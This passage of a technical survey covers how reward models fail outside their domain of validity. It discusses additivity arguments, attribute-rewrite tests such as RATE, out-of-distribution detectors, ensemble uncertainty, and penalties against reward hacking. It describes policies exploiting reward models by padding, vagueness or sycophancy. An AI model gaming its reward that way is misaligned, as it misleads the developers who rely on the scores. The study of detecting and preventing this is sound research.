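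Girard and Triplett's logic treats the "other things being equal" clause similarly, by attaching an explicit set of statements to a claim and evaluating the claim only in situations that agree on every statement in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach to preference logic by Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman that groups situations by the listed features and compares them only within a group. A developer could adopt the same rule when using a reward model. In best-of-16 selection, for example, a separate check could first discard the inaccurate answers, and the reward model would then choose only among accurate answers of similar length, so the choice would not depend on how the model weighs accuracy against length.

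This rule doesn't score trade-offs, which are often what a developer wants a score for. If none of the sixteen answers is accurate, the rule selects none of them. An error in the accuracy check can also put two answers in the same class when they belong in different ones.

### From one context to all contexts

The step from a controlled comparison to a general rule is tempting because the comparison seems to isolate the feature. With length as the feature, the full inference runs as follows:

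1. Two answers differ only in length.
2. The longer answer is better, so length makes a difference here.
3. If a feature makes a difference in one pair, it makes a difference in every pair that differs only in that feature.
4. An answer's quality is the sum of separate contributions from its features, and the contribution of length doesn't depend on the others.
5. Therefore, adding the same amount of length improves every answer by the same amount.

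Strictly, the conclusion also requires each additional word to add the same amount to quality, and the fourth step doesn't guarantee that. The contribution of length could rise up to 300 words and then fall, and quality would still be a sum.

Moral philosophers have argued about this inference for decades. They usually discuss the negative version, which infers that a feature makes no difference anywhere from the fact that it makes none in one pair of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes to the bathroom with the same plan, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels judges that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

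Some critics object to the comparison itself. Scott Hill argues that Jones could have either killed his cousin or let him die, while Smith had no option of merely letting his cousin die. If this difference matters morally, the two cases differ in more than one relevant feature, and the first premise is false.

Shelly Kagan's objection applies even to a perfectly matched pair. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argues that inferences like Rachels's assume the third premise, and that this premise relies on the fourth, which he calls the additive assumption. He gives two reasons to doubt it. First, a philosopher can describe another pair of cases, again differing only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If one pair can establish a general rule, so can the other, and the two rules contradict each other. Second, moral factors might multiply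 or combine in some other way instead of adding up.

If the value of detail in an answer is multiplied by the answer's reliability, then detail adds a lot to a reliable answer and nothing to a completely unreliable one. A test on reliable answers would measure the benefit of detail correctly, but anyone who applied the result to unreliable answers would overestimate the benefit.

Sometimes no set of additive weights can fit the correct judgments. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, imagines a bomb that goes off only if its two switches are in opposite positions. The switches now match, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one. People should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. Suppose we code each villain's success as 1 and failure as −1, with weights w₁ and w₂. There is no reason to panic if both succeed or both fail, so w₁ + w₂ and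 −w₁ − w₂ must both be negative. This is impossible because the two sums add to zero.

The best reply is that Keeling's example describes the wrong features. The reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and an additive model can easily include that one feature. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, treats additivity as a rule for describing values, so if the features don't add up, one should look for better ones. For instance, happiness seems good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, which looks like a failure of additivity. Schwarz would say the relevant feature is whether people get what they deserve.

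Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that such a redescription always exists if the features can be arbitrary statements. He gives values of 6, 4, 2 and 0 to a person who is virtuous and happy, virtuous and unhappy, vicious and unhappy, and vicious and happy. The same values can serve for answers that are accurate and long, accurate and short, inaccurate and short, and inaccurate and long. Brown's method divides each description into statements about what the answer is not:

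| Statement about the answer | Value |
|---|---|
| It is not both accurate and long | −2 |
| It is not both accurate and short | 0 |
| It is not both inaccurate and short | 2 |
| It is not both inaccurate and long | 4 |

The last three statements are true of an accurate, long answer, and their values add up to 6. The first three are true of an inaccurate, long answer, and their values add up to 0. The other two sums are also correct, so additivity holds for values that seemed to violate it.

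This defends additivity but not the inference. Ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 such statements, one for each possible description, and calculating their values requires already knowing the value of every description. Brown himself concludes that additivity places no constraint on the values of complete descriptions. Additivity therefore gives a reward model trained on accurate answers no basis for predicting how length affects inaccurate ones. Schwarz's approach is more promising in practice, because a single better feature, such as the amount of correct information, might have a stable effect where length does not.

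Keeling also mentions the possibility of claiming additivity only for some cases. We can test such a claim for a reward model by taking four answers that combine two lengths with two levels of accuracy, and asking people how strongly they prefer the longer answer at each level of accuracy. If the two features are additive, the preferences should be equally strong. With the values above, length adds 2 points to an accurate answer and subtracts 2 from an inaccurate one, so additivity fails. Ten features form 45 pairs to test, and three features could still interact even if every pair passes.

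### The charge that the clause is empty

A skeptic might object that adding "other things being equal" to a claim makes it empty. Suppose a developer says that longer answers are better, other things being equal, and an annotator then picks the shorter of two answers. The developer can reply that other things must have been unequal, perhaps because the longer answer was dull. If the developer can always add a new exception after the fact, no annotator's choice can count against the claim.

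Baron and colleagues could face a version of this charge, that their effective laws are just ceteris paribus laws under another name. They concede that the conditions on ceteris paribus laws are notoriously hard to spell out and may become trivial. They argue that effective laws avoid this problem because one can specify a law's domain by properties of the physical systems, such as their energy or the strength of gravity. A physicist can measure those properties without checking whether the law holds.

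An "other things being equal" clause about answers can meet the same standard if someone writes down its conditions before looking at annotators' choices, in terms that can be checked without knowing those choices. A condition on word count meets the standard easily, and one on accuracy can meet it if a fact-checker reviews each answer without being told which one won. "Not dull" meets it only if separate raters judge dullness, and "free of anything that would put a reader off" doesn't meet it. If annotators then prefer shorter answers within the stated conditions, the claim that they prefer longer ones is wrong and the developer has to narrow it. The narrower claim has to be tested on new pairs of answers, because the developer used the old pairs to write it.

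A clause can also become empty by holding too much fixed. Girard and Triplett discuss the well-known claim that if President Nixon had pressed a certain button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. They want to exclude situations in which a small miracle stops the missile, so they hold the absence of miracles fixed. But the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says to hold fixed everything the claim doesn't mention, which here includes the fact that no missile was launched. Their model contains no situation in which Nixon presses the button, no miracle occurs and no missile launches, so under this rule the claim is true only because it applies to nothing.

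Length raises the same difficulty, because nobody can make an answer longer while keeping its words, information and amount of repetition the same. Anyone making a claim about length therefore has to specify what the extra words may change. "Longer because it contains more relevant facts" and "longer because it repeats itself" are different features, and people probably like the first much more.

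### Changing one attribute at a time

Researchers can test how a reward model responds to a feature by changing that feature in an answer and scoring both versions. This is better than comparing the average scores of answers that have the feature with those that don't. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why with the example of sentiment. If the negative answers in a dataset also have more typos, their scores will be lower even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

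Their method asks a language model to rewrite each answer, for example to express negative instead of positive sentiment and change nothing else. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where R is the reward model's score, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. Apart from that attribute, the two versions should be identical. This is a ceteris paribus comparison applied to the reward model instead of a person.

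Rewrites rarely meet this condition. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used for rewriting, nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. In one check, they had it reverse the sentiment of answers from Anthropic's preference data and then reverse it back. If only sentiment had changed, the reward model ArmoRM should have given the twice-rewritten answers about the same distribution of scores as the originals, but the distribution shifted visibly.

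They correct for these side effects by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a negative film review full of typos scores 1.0. A positive rewrite, with the typos corrected, scores 3.0. A second rewrite, negative again but still spelled correctly, scores 2.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that positive sentiment is worth 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which contains typos, gives 0.5 points.

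The proof that this works on average depends on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that the score is a sum,

score = g(attribute, features that rewriting never changes) + h(side effects)

With a single rewrite, the difference in scores includes the change in h that occurs when the rewriter's spelling and style replace the original's. With two rewrites, both values of h come from the same distribution, so they cancel on average and leave the difference in g.

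The second assumption is a limited version of the additivity that Kagan questioned. If it fails but the first assumption holds, the double rewrite still measures the average effect of the attribute in answers with the rewriter's habits. For example, sentiment might affect the reward less when an answer is full of typos, and the test would then overstate sentiment's effect in such answers. The clause for such a result should therefore include "in text polished by GPT-4o."

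Length is likely to violate the first assumption. A rewriter may invent details, some of them false, when it lengthens an answer, but it mainly leaves things out when it shortens one. False details therefore appear more on one side of the comparison, and their effect doesn't cancel. Reber and colleagues note that the wording of the instruction also matters, because asking for a "more helpful" answer changes different attributes than asking for one that is more helpful by adding relevant information.

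A reward model that favors an attribute is not necessarily wrong, since people may like it too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore used the RATE procedure to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), and compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered answers. The mismatch, which the paper calls miscalibration, was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure. In one example, a reward model preferred an answer that made many broad claims without specifics.

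These figures suggest that the reward models' domain of validity differs by attribute. The models came much closer to people's preferences on structure than on vagueness, so a developer has more reason to trust them to choose between a plain paragraph and a list than between a broad claim and a specific one. They were also substantially miscalibrated on length and sycophancy, although they favored agreeable answers about as often as people did. Even a match on sycophancy would show only that a reward model tracks people's choices, which doesn't help a developer who wants answers that don't flatter.

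Language models used as judges had their largest mismatches on length and vagueness, so an attribute that is safe to vary under one kind of judge may need to stay fixed under another.

An average effect can also hide a reversal in the preference. RATE can estimate the effect separately for answers that already have an attribute and for answers that lack it, and Reber and colleagues found that the two estimates can differ substantially. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of short and long answers. Lengthening the short ones raises their scores by 1.0 point on average, and shortening the long ones raises theirs by 0.5 points. The overall effect of length is then (1.0 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 points. A developer who saw only this figure would conclude that length raises scores a little, and would miss that it lowers them in the long group.

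## Out-of-distribution detection for reward models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how much each prompt-answer pair differs from a reward model's training data and flags pairs that score above a threshold. Unlike tests that rewrite answers one attribute at a time, it isn't limited to attributes that someone thought to vary. It also needs no human labels, so a developer can run it on every answer and drop or penalize the flagged ones during best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. It helps only if the reward model makes more errors on unfamiliar answers than on familiar ones.

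### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of an unfamiliarity score and a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the unfamiliar inputs but also flags more of the familiar ones, so researchers usually report two figures that don't depend on the choice of threshold.

The first is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

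The second is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A lower rate is better.

A detector can have a decent AUROC but a poor FPR@95. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If their means are 1 apart, the AUROC is 76%, but the FPR@95 is 74%, meaning the detector accepts 74% of unfamiliar inputs as familiar. If the means are 2 apart, the AUROC is 92% and the FPR@95 is 36%. If they are 3 apart, the AUROC is 98% and the FPR@95 is 9%.

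When unfamiliar answers are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. An FPR@95 of 71% means that the detector misses 71% of unfamiliar answers at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are unfamiliar, it flags 29 of them along with 495 familiar answers, so about one flag in eighteen is correct.

### New prompts and new answers

A reward model may be given unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses or both. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For a prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. For a response shift, they kept the prompts of a general dataset and had a different language model write the responses.

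One study compared ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization. The ordinary models were more accurate in 52% of experiments on data like the training data, but in over 90% on data from other sources. Testing only on data like the training data would not have shown this difference.

Optimization mainly causes response shifts. A developer can keep the prompts the same throughout training, but the policy's answers change as it learns.

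LeVine, Pikus and colleagues made an early measurement of both kinds of shift in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of English summaries that people had compared, then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

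| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times as much as translating the prompts. If the calibration errors are all due to overconfidence, the model's confidence barely changed, from about 87% on English pairs to 86% on pairs with translated answers.

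LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. As they changed more words in the answers, accuracy fell before confidence did, so confidence was most misleading for mildly unfamiliar answers. The translations behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed. For badly garbled answers, confidence had fallen as far as accuracy, and calibration was better than on the original English. This has little practical value, because reward models don't need to rank gibberish, and the human labels may no longer apply to it.

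Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. Nobody can check a summary against random words, so the model must have judged many summaries by their text alone. Low sensitivity to unfamiliar prompts can therefore indicate that a reward model neglects the prompt.

These results come from one small model and one task, and they date from 2023, which is old for this field, so they are more useful as a baseline than as an estimate for current reward models.

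### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the shifts with the energy score, which they borrowed from image classification. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it is

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward model's score. A higher energy counts as less familiar. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give an energy of −2.2, and scores of −2.0 and −3.5 give 1.8. The method requires only the scores, so it works even if a company keeps the reward model's weights and training data secret.

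The detector's AUROC was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers, and 77% when both were translated. Its FPR@95 was between 60% and 72%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution text also accepted most of the translated text. Text was easier to detect when its words were more heavily corrupted.

The energy score is limited as a check on a reward model's domain because it depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which Bradley-Terry training does not fix for each prompt. Adding ten to the rewards of both responses lowers the energy by ten but leaves the training loss unchanged. A classifier's outputs can be shifted in the same way, so the energy score can still work in practice, but training on comparisons does not ensure that it will.

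The second, more serious weakness is that an answer that exploits the reward model to get a very high score looks more familiar than an ordinary answer. This happens because optimization raises scores, and higher scores mean lower energy.

### Extrapolation error in value models

In the late 2010s, researchers in offline reinforcement learning described a problem that can be more severe than a reward model's errors on new answers. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions, such as a log of a robot's movements, and the policy can't try anything new during training. Many of its algorithms train a value model on targets of the form

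reward now + γ × highest predicted value of any action in the next situation

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The record contains only some of the possible actions. For the others the network has to extrapolate, and the errors it makes are called extrapolation error.

Taking the highest prediction selects the overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth zero, and the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten predictions is then 1.5 on average. With γ = 0.9, this adds 1.4 to the target for the preceding action, which raises the target for the action before that. If each step adds a fresh error of this size, the overestimate approaches 14. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get no reward and correct its prediction, but an offline learner can't correct the error this way because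 it can't try the action.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from the predicted value of unfamiliar actions or keeping the policy away from them. For example, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on the recorded situations and actions. If the model reconstructs a new action less accurately than it reconstructs 99% of familiar ones, the method treats that action as out of distribution. It detected large disturbances of the actions almost perfectly, but small ones less reliably. Mild shifts were also the hardest to detect in LeVine and colleagues' garbled summaries.

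A policy trained against a frozen reward model is like an offline learner, since it can write new answers but gets no new labels. The reward model learns from human choices rather than its own predictions, so its errors don't build up from step to step as an offline learner's do. But training still favors answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is why researchers have also applied pessimism to language models.

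### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine pessimism with a reward model designed to make unusual answers stand out. Their model, InfoRM, has a bottleneck that discards information which doesn't help to predict annotators' choices. Detection takes four steps:

1. An encoder turns each prompt and answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, plus some random noise, and a small network turns the vector into a score. Training improves the predictions of annotators' choices while penalizing the KL divergence between each vector's distribution and a standard bell curve. The penalty makes it costly to keep information.
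2. The encoder processes a set of answers from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The developer calculates the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction.
3. For each new answer with vector s, the developer calculates the Mahalanobis distance, √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).
4. If the distance is larger than the starting policy's answers would produce 1% of the time, the answer counts as an outlier. The share of outliers is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

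The Mahalanobis distance measures an answer's deviation from the mean relative to how much familiar answers vary in that direction. Suppose familiar answers have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A deviation of 2 along the first axis gives a distance of 2, but a deviation of 0.5 along the second gives a distance of 5.

If the vectors follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 128, and only 1% of familiar answers exceed about 168. Miao and colleagues first remove the starting policy's most extreme answers so that the remaining vectors are closer to a normal distribution.

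They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training, and give a theoretical reason for doing so. Assume that the true score is a weighted sum of the features in the vector. The preference data determine the weights well in directions where the answers varied a lot, and poorly where they varied little. Among all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the data, the lowest score for an answer with features h is

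estimated score − √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where B sets how far the weights may be from the estimate. With the features measured from their average, the second term is the Mahalanobis distance. The penalized reward is then a worst-case score, provided that the features include everything that matters and that the answers in the preference data resemble the starting policy's.

The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking had much larger distances than the policies' other answers. During training against a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first, then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point produced better policies than using a KL penalty.

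GPT-4 also compared the trained policies. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won 59.8% of comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model and lost 10.9%. InfoRM without the penalty won 58.5% and lost 13.9%, so most of the gain came from the bottleneck. The penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where the policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons with the policy trained with InfoRM alone and lost 16.3%.

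Calculating the distance takes little compute. With 128 dimensions, it takes about 16,000 multiplications per answer, while a full KL calculation covers a vocabulary of 30,000 to 150,000 entries for every token. Developers also have to train a new reward model and choose how strongly to compress, which takes more work than calculating the distance. When Miao and colleagues compressed too little, outliers returned late in training.

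A developer can't simply apply the distance to an existing reward model, because outliers in a standard model's features did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Simpler distances failed even in InfoRM's features, where hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance.

The labels limit what the experiments can show. Miao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to mark an answer as hacked if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. Such answers are likely to differ from the starting policy's. A fluent answer with an invented fact would not have counted as hacked, so the results don't show whether its distance would be large.

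### Penalizing answers that are hard to predict

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures unfamiliarity by prediction error, using a method that works with an existing reward model. An older technique, curiosity, encourages an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. The paper's method, "caution", penalizes such cases instead.

The method first samples answers from the policy to a set of ordinary prompts. A small network, the predictor, then learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for these answers, taken from its tenth layer. When the policy later writes N answers to a new prompt, the method calculates for each one

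adjusted score = r − λ × ‖P − T‖²

where r is the reward model's score, T is the vector of its internal features, P is the predictor's guess at that vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. It keeps the answer with the highest adjusted score. The predictor has seen only typical answers, so its guesses should be worse for unusual ones.

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and an OpenAssistant reward model. The target was a correct final answer. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

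| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. At N = 512 on BigBench-Hard, the reward model's choices were almost always wrong, and including its score halved the accuracy of selecting by familiarity.

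Two examples show what the penalty responds to. One problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry, given that Sarah does four times as much as David and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. A long answer got this wrong because it halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In the other problem, about the animals in a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The pet shop answer gave its final number in the format the instructions required, while the laundry answer did not.

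Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, but some don't present it in the required form, and familiarity filters these out. A simple program could also do that. The results therefore don't show how much the method would help with reasoning errors in correctly formatted answers.

The predictor has to be good, but a better predictor does not always improve selection. Larger predictors reproduced the features about twice as accurately as smaller ones but led to slightly worse selection, presumably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Predicting the reward model's own features was also important. When the target was the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features.

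Training the predictor requires no new labels, and it used at most 5,000 examples and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Checking an answer adds about as much computation as scoring it. Choosing λ is harder because the best value depends on how reliable the reward model is, and a developer needs some correct answers to measure that.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified model where the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error that comes entirely from unfamiliar features. If the true reward and the error follow bell curves with standard deviations a and b, ordinary best-of-N achieves a share a/√(a² + b²) of the possible gain, or 71% when they are equal. With a good enough predictor, caution's share approaches 100% as N grows. But ordinary best-of-N never gets worse with larger N in this model, so the proof doesn't explain the decline in the experiments.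 It also assumes that the reward model makes no errors on familiar features. The pet-shop answer was highly familiar, and the reward model ranked it near the bottom.

### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar inputs with a network trained for another task, because the network learns features that help with its task, and these may not include the ones that distinguish new inputs from old. Their evidence comes from classifiers, mostly of images, but the argument applies to reward models too.

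In one experiment, a network was trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested on dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in the training required the network to separate them. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. Similarly, training a reward model only on factually accurate answers does not require it to learn features that reveal a false one.

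Low confidence is also a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. A familiar photograph of two objects leaves a classifier unsure how to label it, while an unfamiliar image can strongly resemble one class. Across 14 image models, detectors based on the classifier's outputs had an average FPR@95 above 60%. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest had an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could remove.

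Modeling the familiar data directly doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, values are less likely the further they are from 0 in either direction, and using this to detect unfamiliar values gives an AUROC of 86%. Ranking values from lowest to highest gives 92%, because the unfamiliar values tend to be higher. Good detection thus requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

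The two newer methods for reward models partly answer this objection and partly confirm it. A developer knows that the unfamiliar answers come from a particular policy optimized for high scores, and both methods improved results in that setting. But Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's features were an unreliable signal, as Li and colleagues would expect. Yu and colleagues found that a more accurate predictor can be a worse detector. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that better models of the familiar images sometimes detected unfamiliar ones less well.

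### Familiar answers and correct scores

Even a perfect detector would only identify unfamiliar answers, and a developer wants to know which scores are wrong. Both kinds of score occur among both kinds of answer:

| | The reward model ranks it correctly | The reward model ranks it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | A clear English summary, like many in the training data, that beats a confused one | An answer in the usual style that beats a better one because it is longer |
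| Unfamiliar answer | A short formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that beats many programs that add them one by one | The laundry answer with the wrong result, ranked first of 1,000 |

A padded answer exploits a bias toward length, which Miao and colleagues trace to annotators' preference for detailed answers. If the training data contain many long, detailed answers that annotators preferred, a padded answer is in distribution. A detector might flag extreme length, but it would not be expected to flag moderate padding.

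The formula is the opposite case. If typical answers to the question all use a loop, the formula is unusual, and a penalty on unfamiliar answers could make best-of-N choose a loop instead. A strong enough penalty would prevent a policy from learning any method that its starting version rarely used, even if the reward model judges the method correctly.

We can roughly count the four cases from the accuracies LeVine and colleagues measured. Out of 1,000 English pairs, the reward model would rank 723 correctly and 277 wrongly. Out of 1,000 pairs with translated answers, it would rank 657 correctly and 343 wrongly. Discarding every translated pair with a perfect translation detector would remove 343 errors but also 657 correct rankings, and would leave the 277 errors in English. Accuracy would rise from 69.0% on all the pairs to 72.3% on those that remain. As a detector of wrong rankings, the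 translation detector would have an AUROC of only 54%.

Unfamiliarity is a much stronger sign that an answer's score is wrong when the answer was heavily selected for that score. Translation changes an answer's language without regard to its score, but best-of-512 sampling selects for high scores and therefore favors answers the reward model overrates. This probably explains why penalizing unfamiliar answers helped Yu and colleagues so much, even though unfamiliarity is a weak sign of scoring errors on translated summaries. A developer should therefore test a detector on answers selected by the intended optimization, and measure how well it finds wrong scores.

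Another approach is to detect reward hacking directly. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark and tests language models that read a transcript and judge whether it contains reward hacking. On open-ended tasks, their AUROC ranged from 82% to 96%. These figures aren't comparable with the energy score's because they measure detection of hacking, not unfamiliarity. The four strongest models were less accurate on two datasets in which an agent uses tools over many turns, and extra training on one kind of task didn't carry over to others. Because these detectors are themselves learned judges, their domains of validity also have to be measured.

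## Uncertainty estimates and what they miss

A reward model can score an unfamiliar answer correctly, so some researchers estimate how wrong each score might be instead of how unusual the answer is. The most common method is to train several reward models on the same preferences and use their disagreement about an answer as a measure of uncertainty. This detects errors that differ between the models but misses errors they all share, which a policy trained on their combined score can still exploit.

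### Noisy labels and missing knowledge

A reward model can assign a preference probability near 0.5 to a pair of answers because people are evenly split between them, or because the training data contains too little about similar answers. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty for the first, which comes from randomness in the labels, and epistemic uncertainty for the second, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty.

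Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 that people prefer the first of two answers, and a developer asks 100 more people to compare them. If 50 choose each answer, the model was right, and further labels won't change the probability. If 95 choose the first, the model was wrong, and the new labels can correct it. The second case shows epistemic uncertainty, which bears directly on the domain of validity because that domain depends on how far the scores are from people's preferences. Noise, shown in the first case, matters indirectly, because a developer needs more labels to learn a preference when the labels are noisy. Human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Neither kind of uncertainty covers doubt about what the developer wanted the labels to represent.

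A single preference probability mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so researchers have changed the reward model to separate them. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes networks that output a probability distribution for the score from Bayesian reward models, which keep a distribution over the network's weights. Bayesian models represent epistemic uncertainty, because many settings of the weights can fit the same limited data. A network that outputs a mean and a variance for each score mostly learns how noisy the labels are. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model the noise itself by estimating how rational the annotators' choices are together with the rewards. They then derive confidence intervals for the rewards and use them in best-of-N selection.

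### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste and colleagues built theirs from copies of one pretrained language model. They trained every copy on the same comparisons, but gave each a different random final layer at the start and a different data order. Ensembles are used in the hope that their members will agree where the data determine the score and disagree elsewhere.

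Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
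|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 2.0 | 2.0 from every member | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer that one member overrates | 1.5 | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Padded answer that all members overrate | 1.0 | 3.0 from every member | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Given only the first two answers, the mean picks the wrong one and the other two rules pick the right one. If the padded answer is also available, all three rules pick it.

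The minimum also depends on each member's offset for the prompt, which comparisons don't determine. If one member's offset is far below the others', that member supplies the minimum for every answer, and the ensemble reduces to a single reward model. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores toward zero.

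Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a less favorable one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

A very large β prevents the adversary from changing anything, so the result is the mean, while a β near zero allows any change, so the result is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly mean − variance/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1.

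The scores for the second answer in the table are far from a bell curve. The exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.7, while the variance penalty gives 0.8, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a low value. The penalty is too large because variance grows with any spread, even when the spread comes from one score that is too high. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few members; with five, the typical relative error is √(2/4), or 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

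Pessimism is a precaution and doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian argument leads to the same formula without the two minus signs. This version raises uncertain scores, so the second answer would get 4.4.

### What the experiments found

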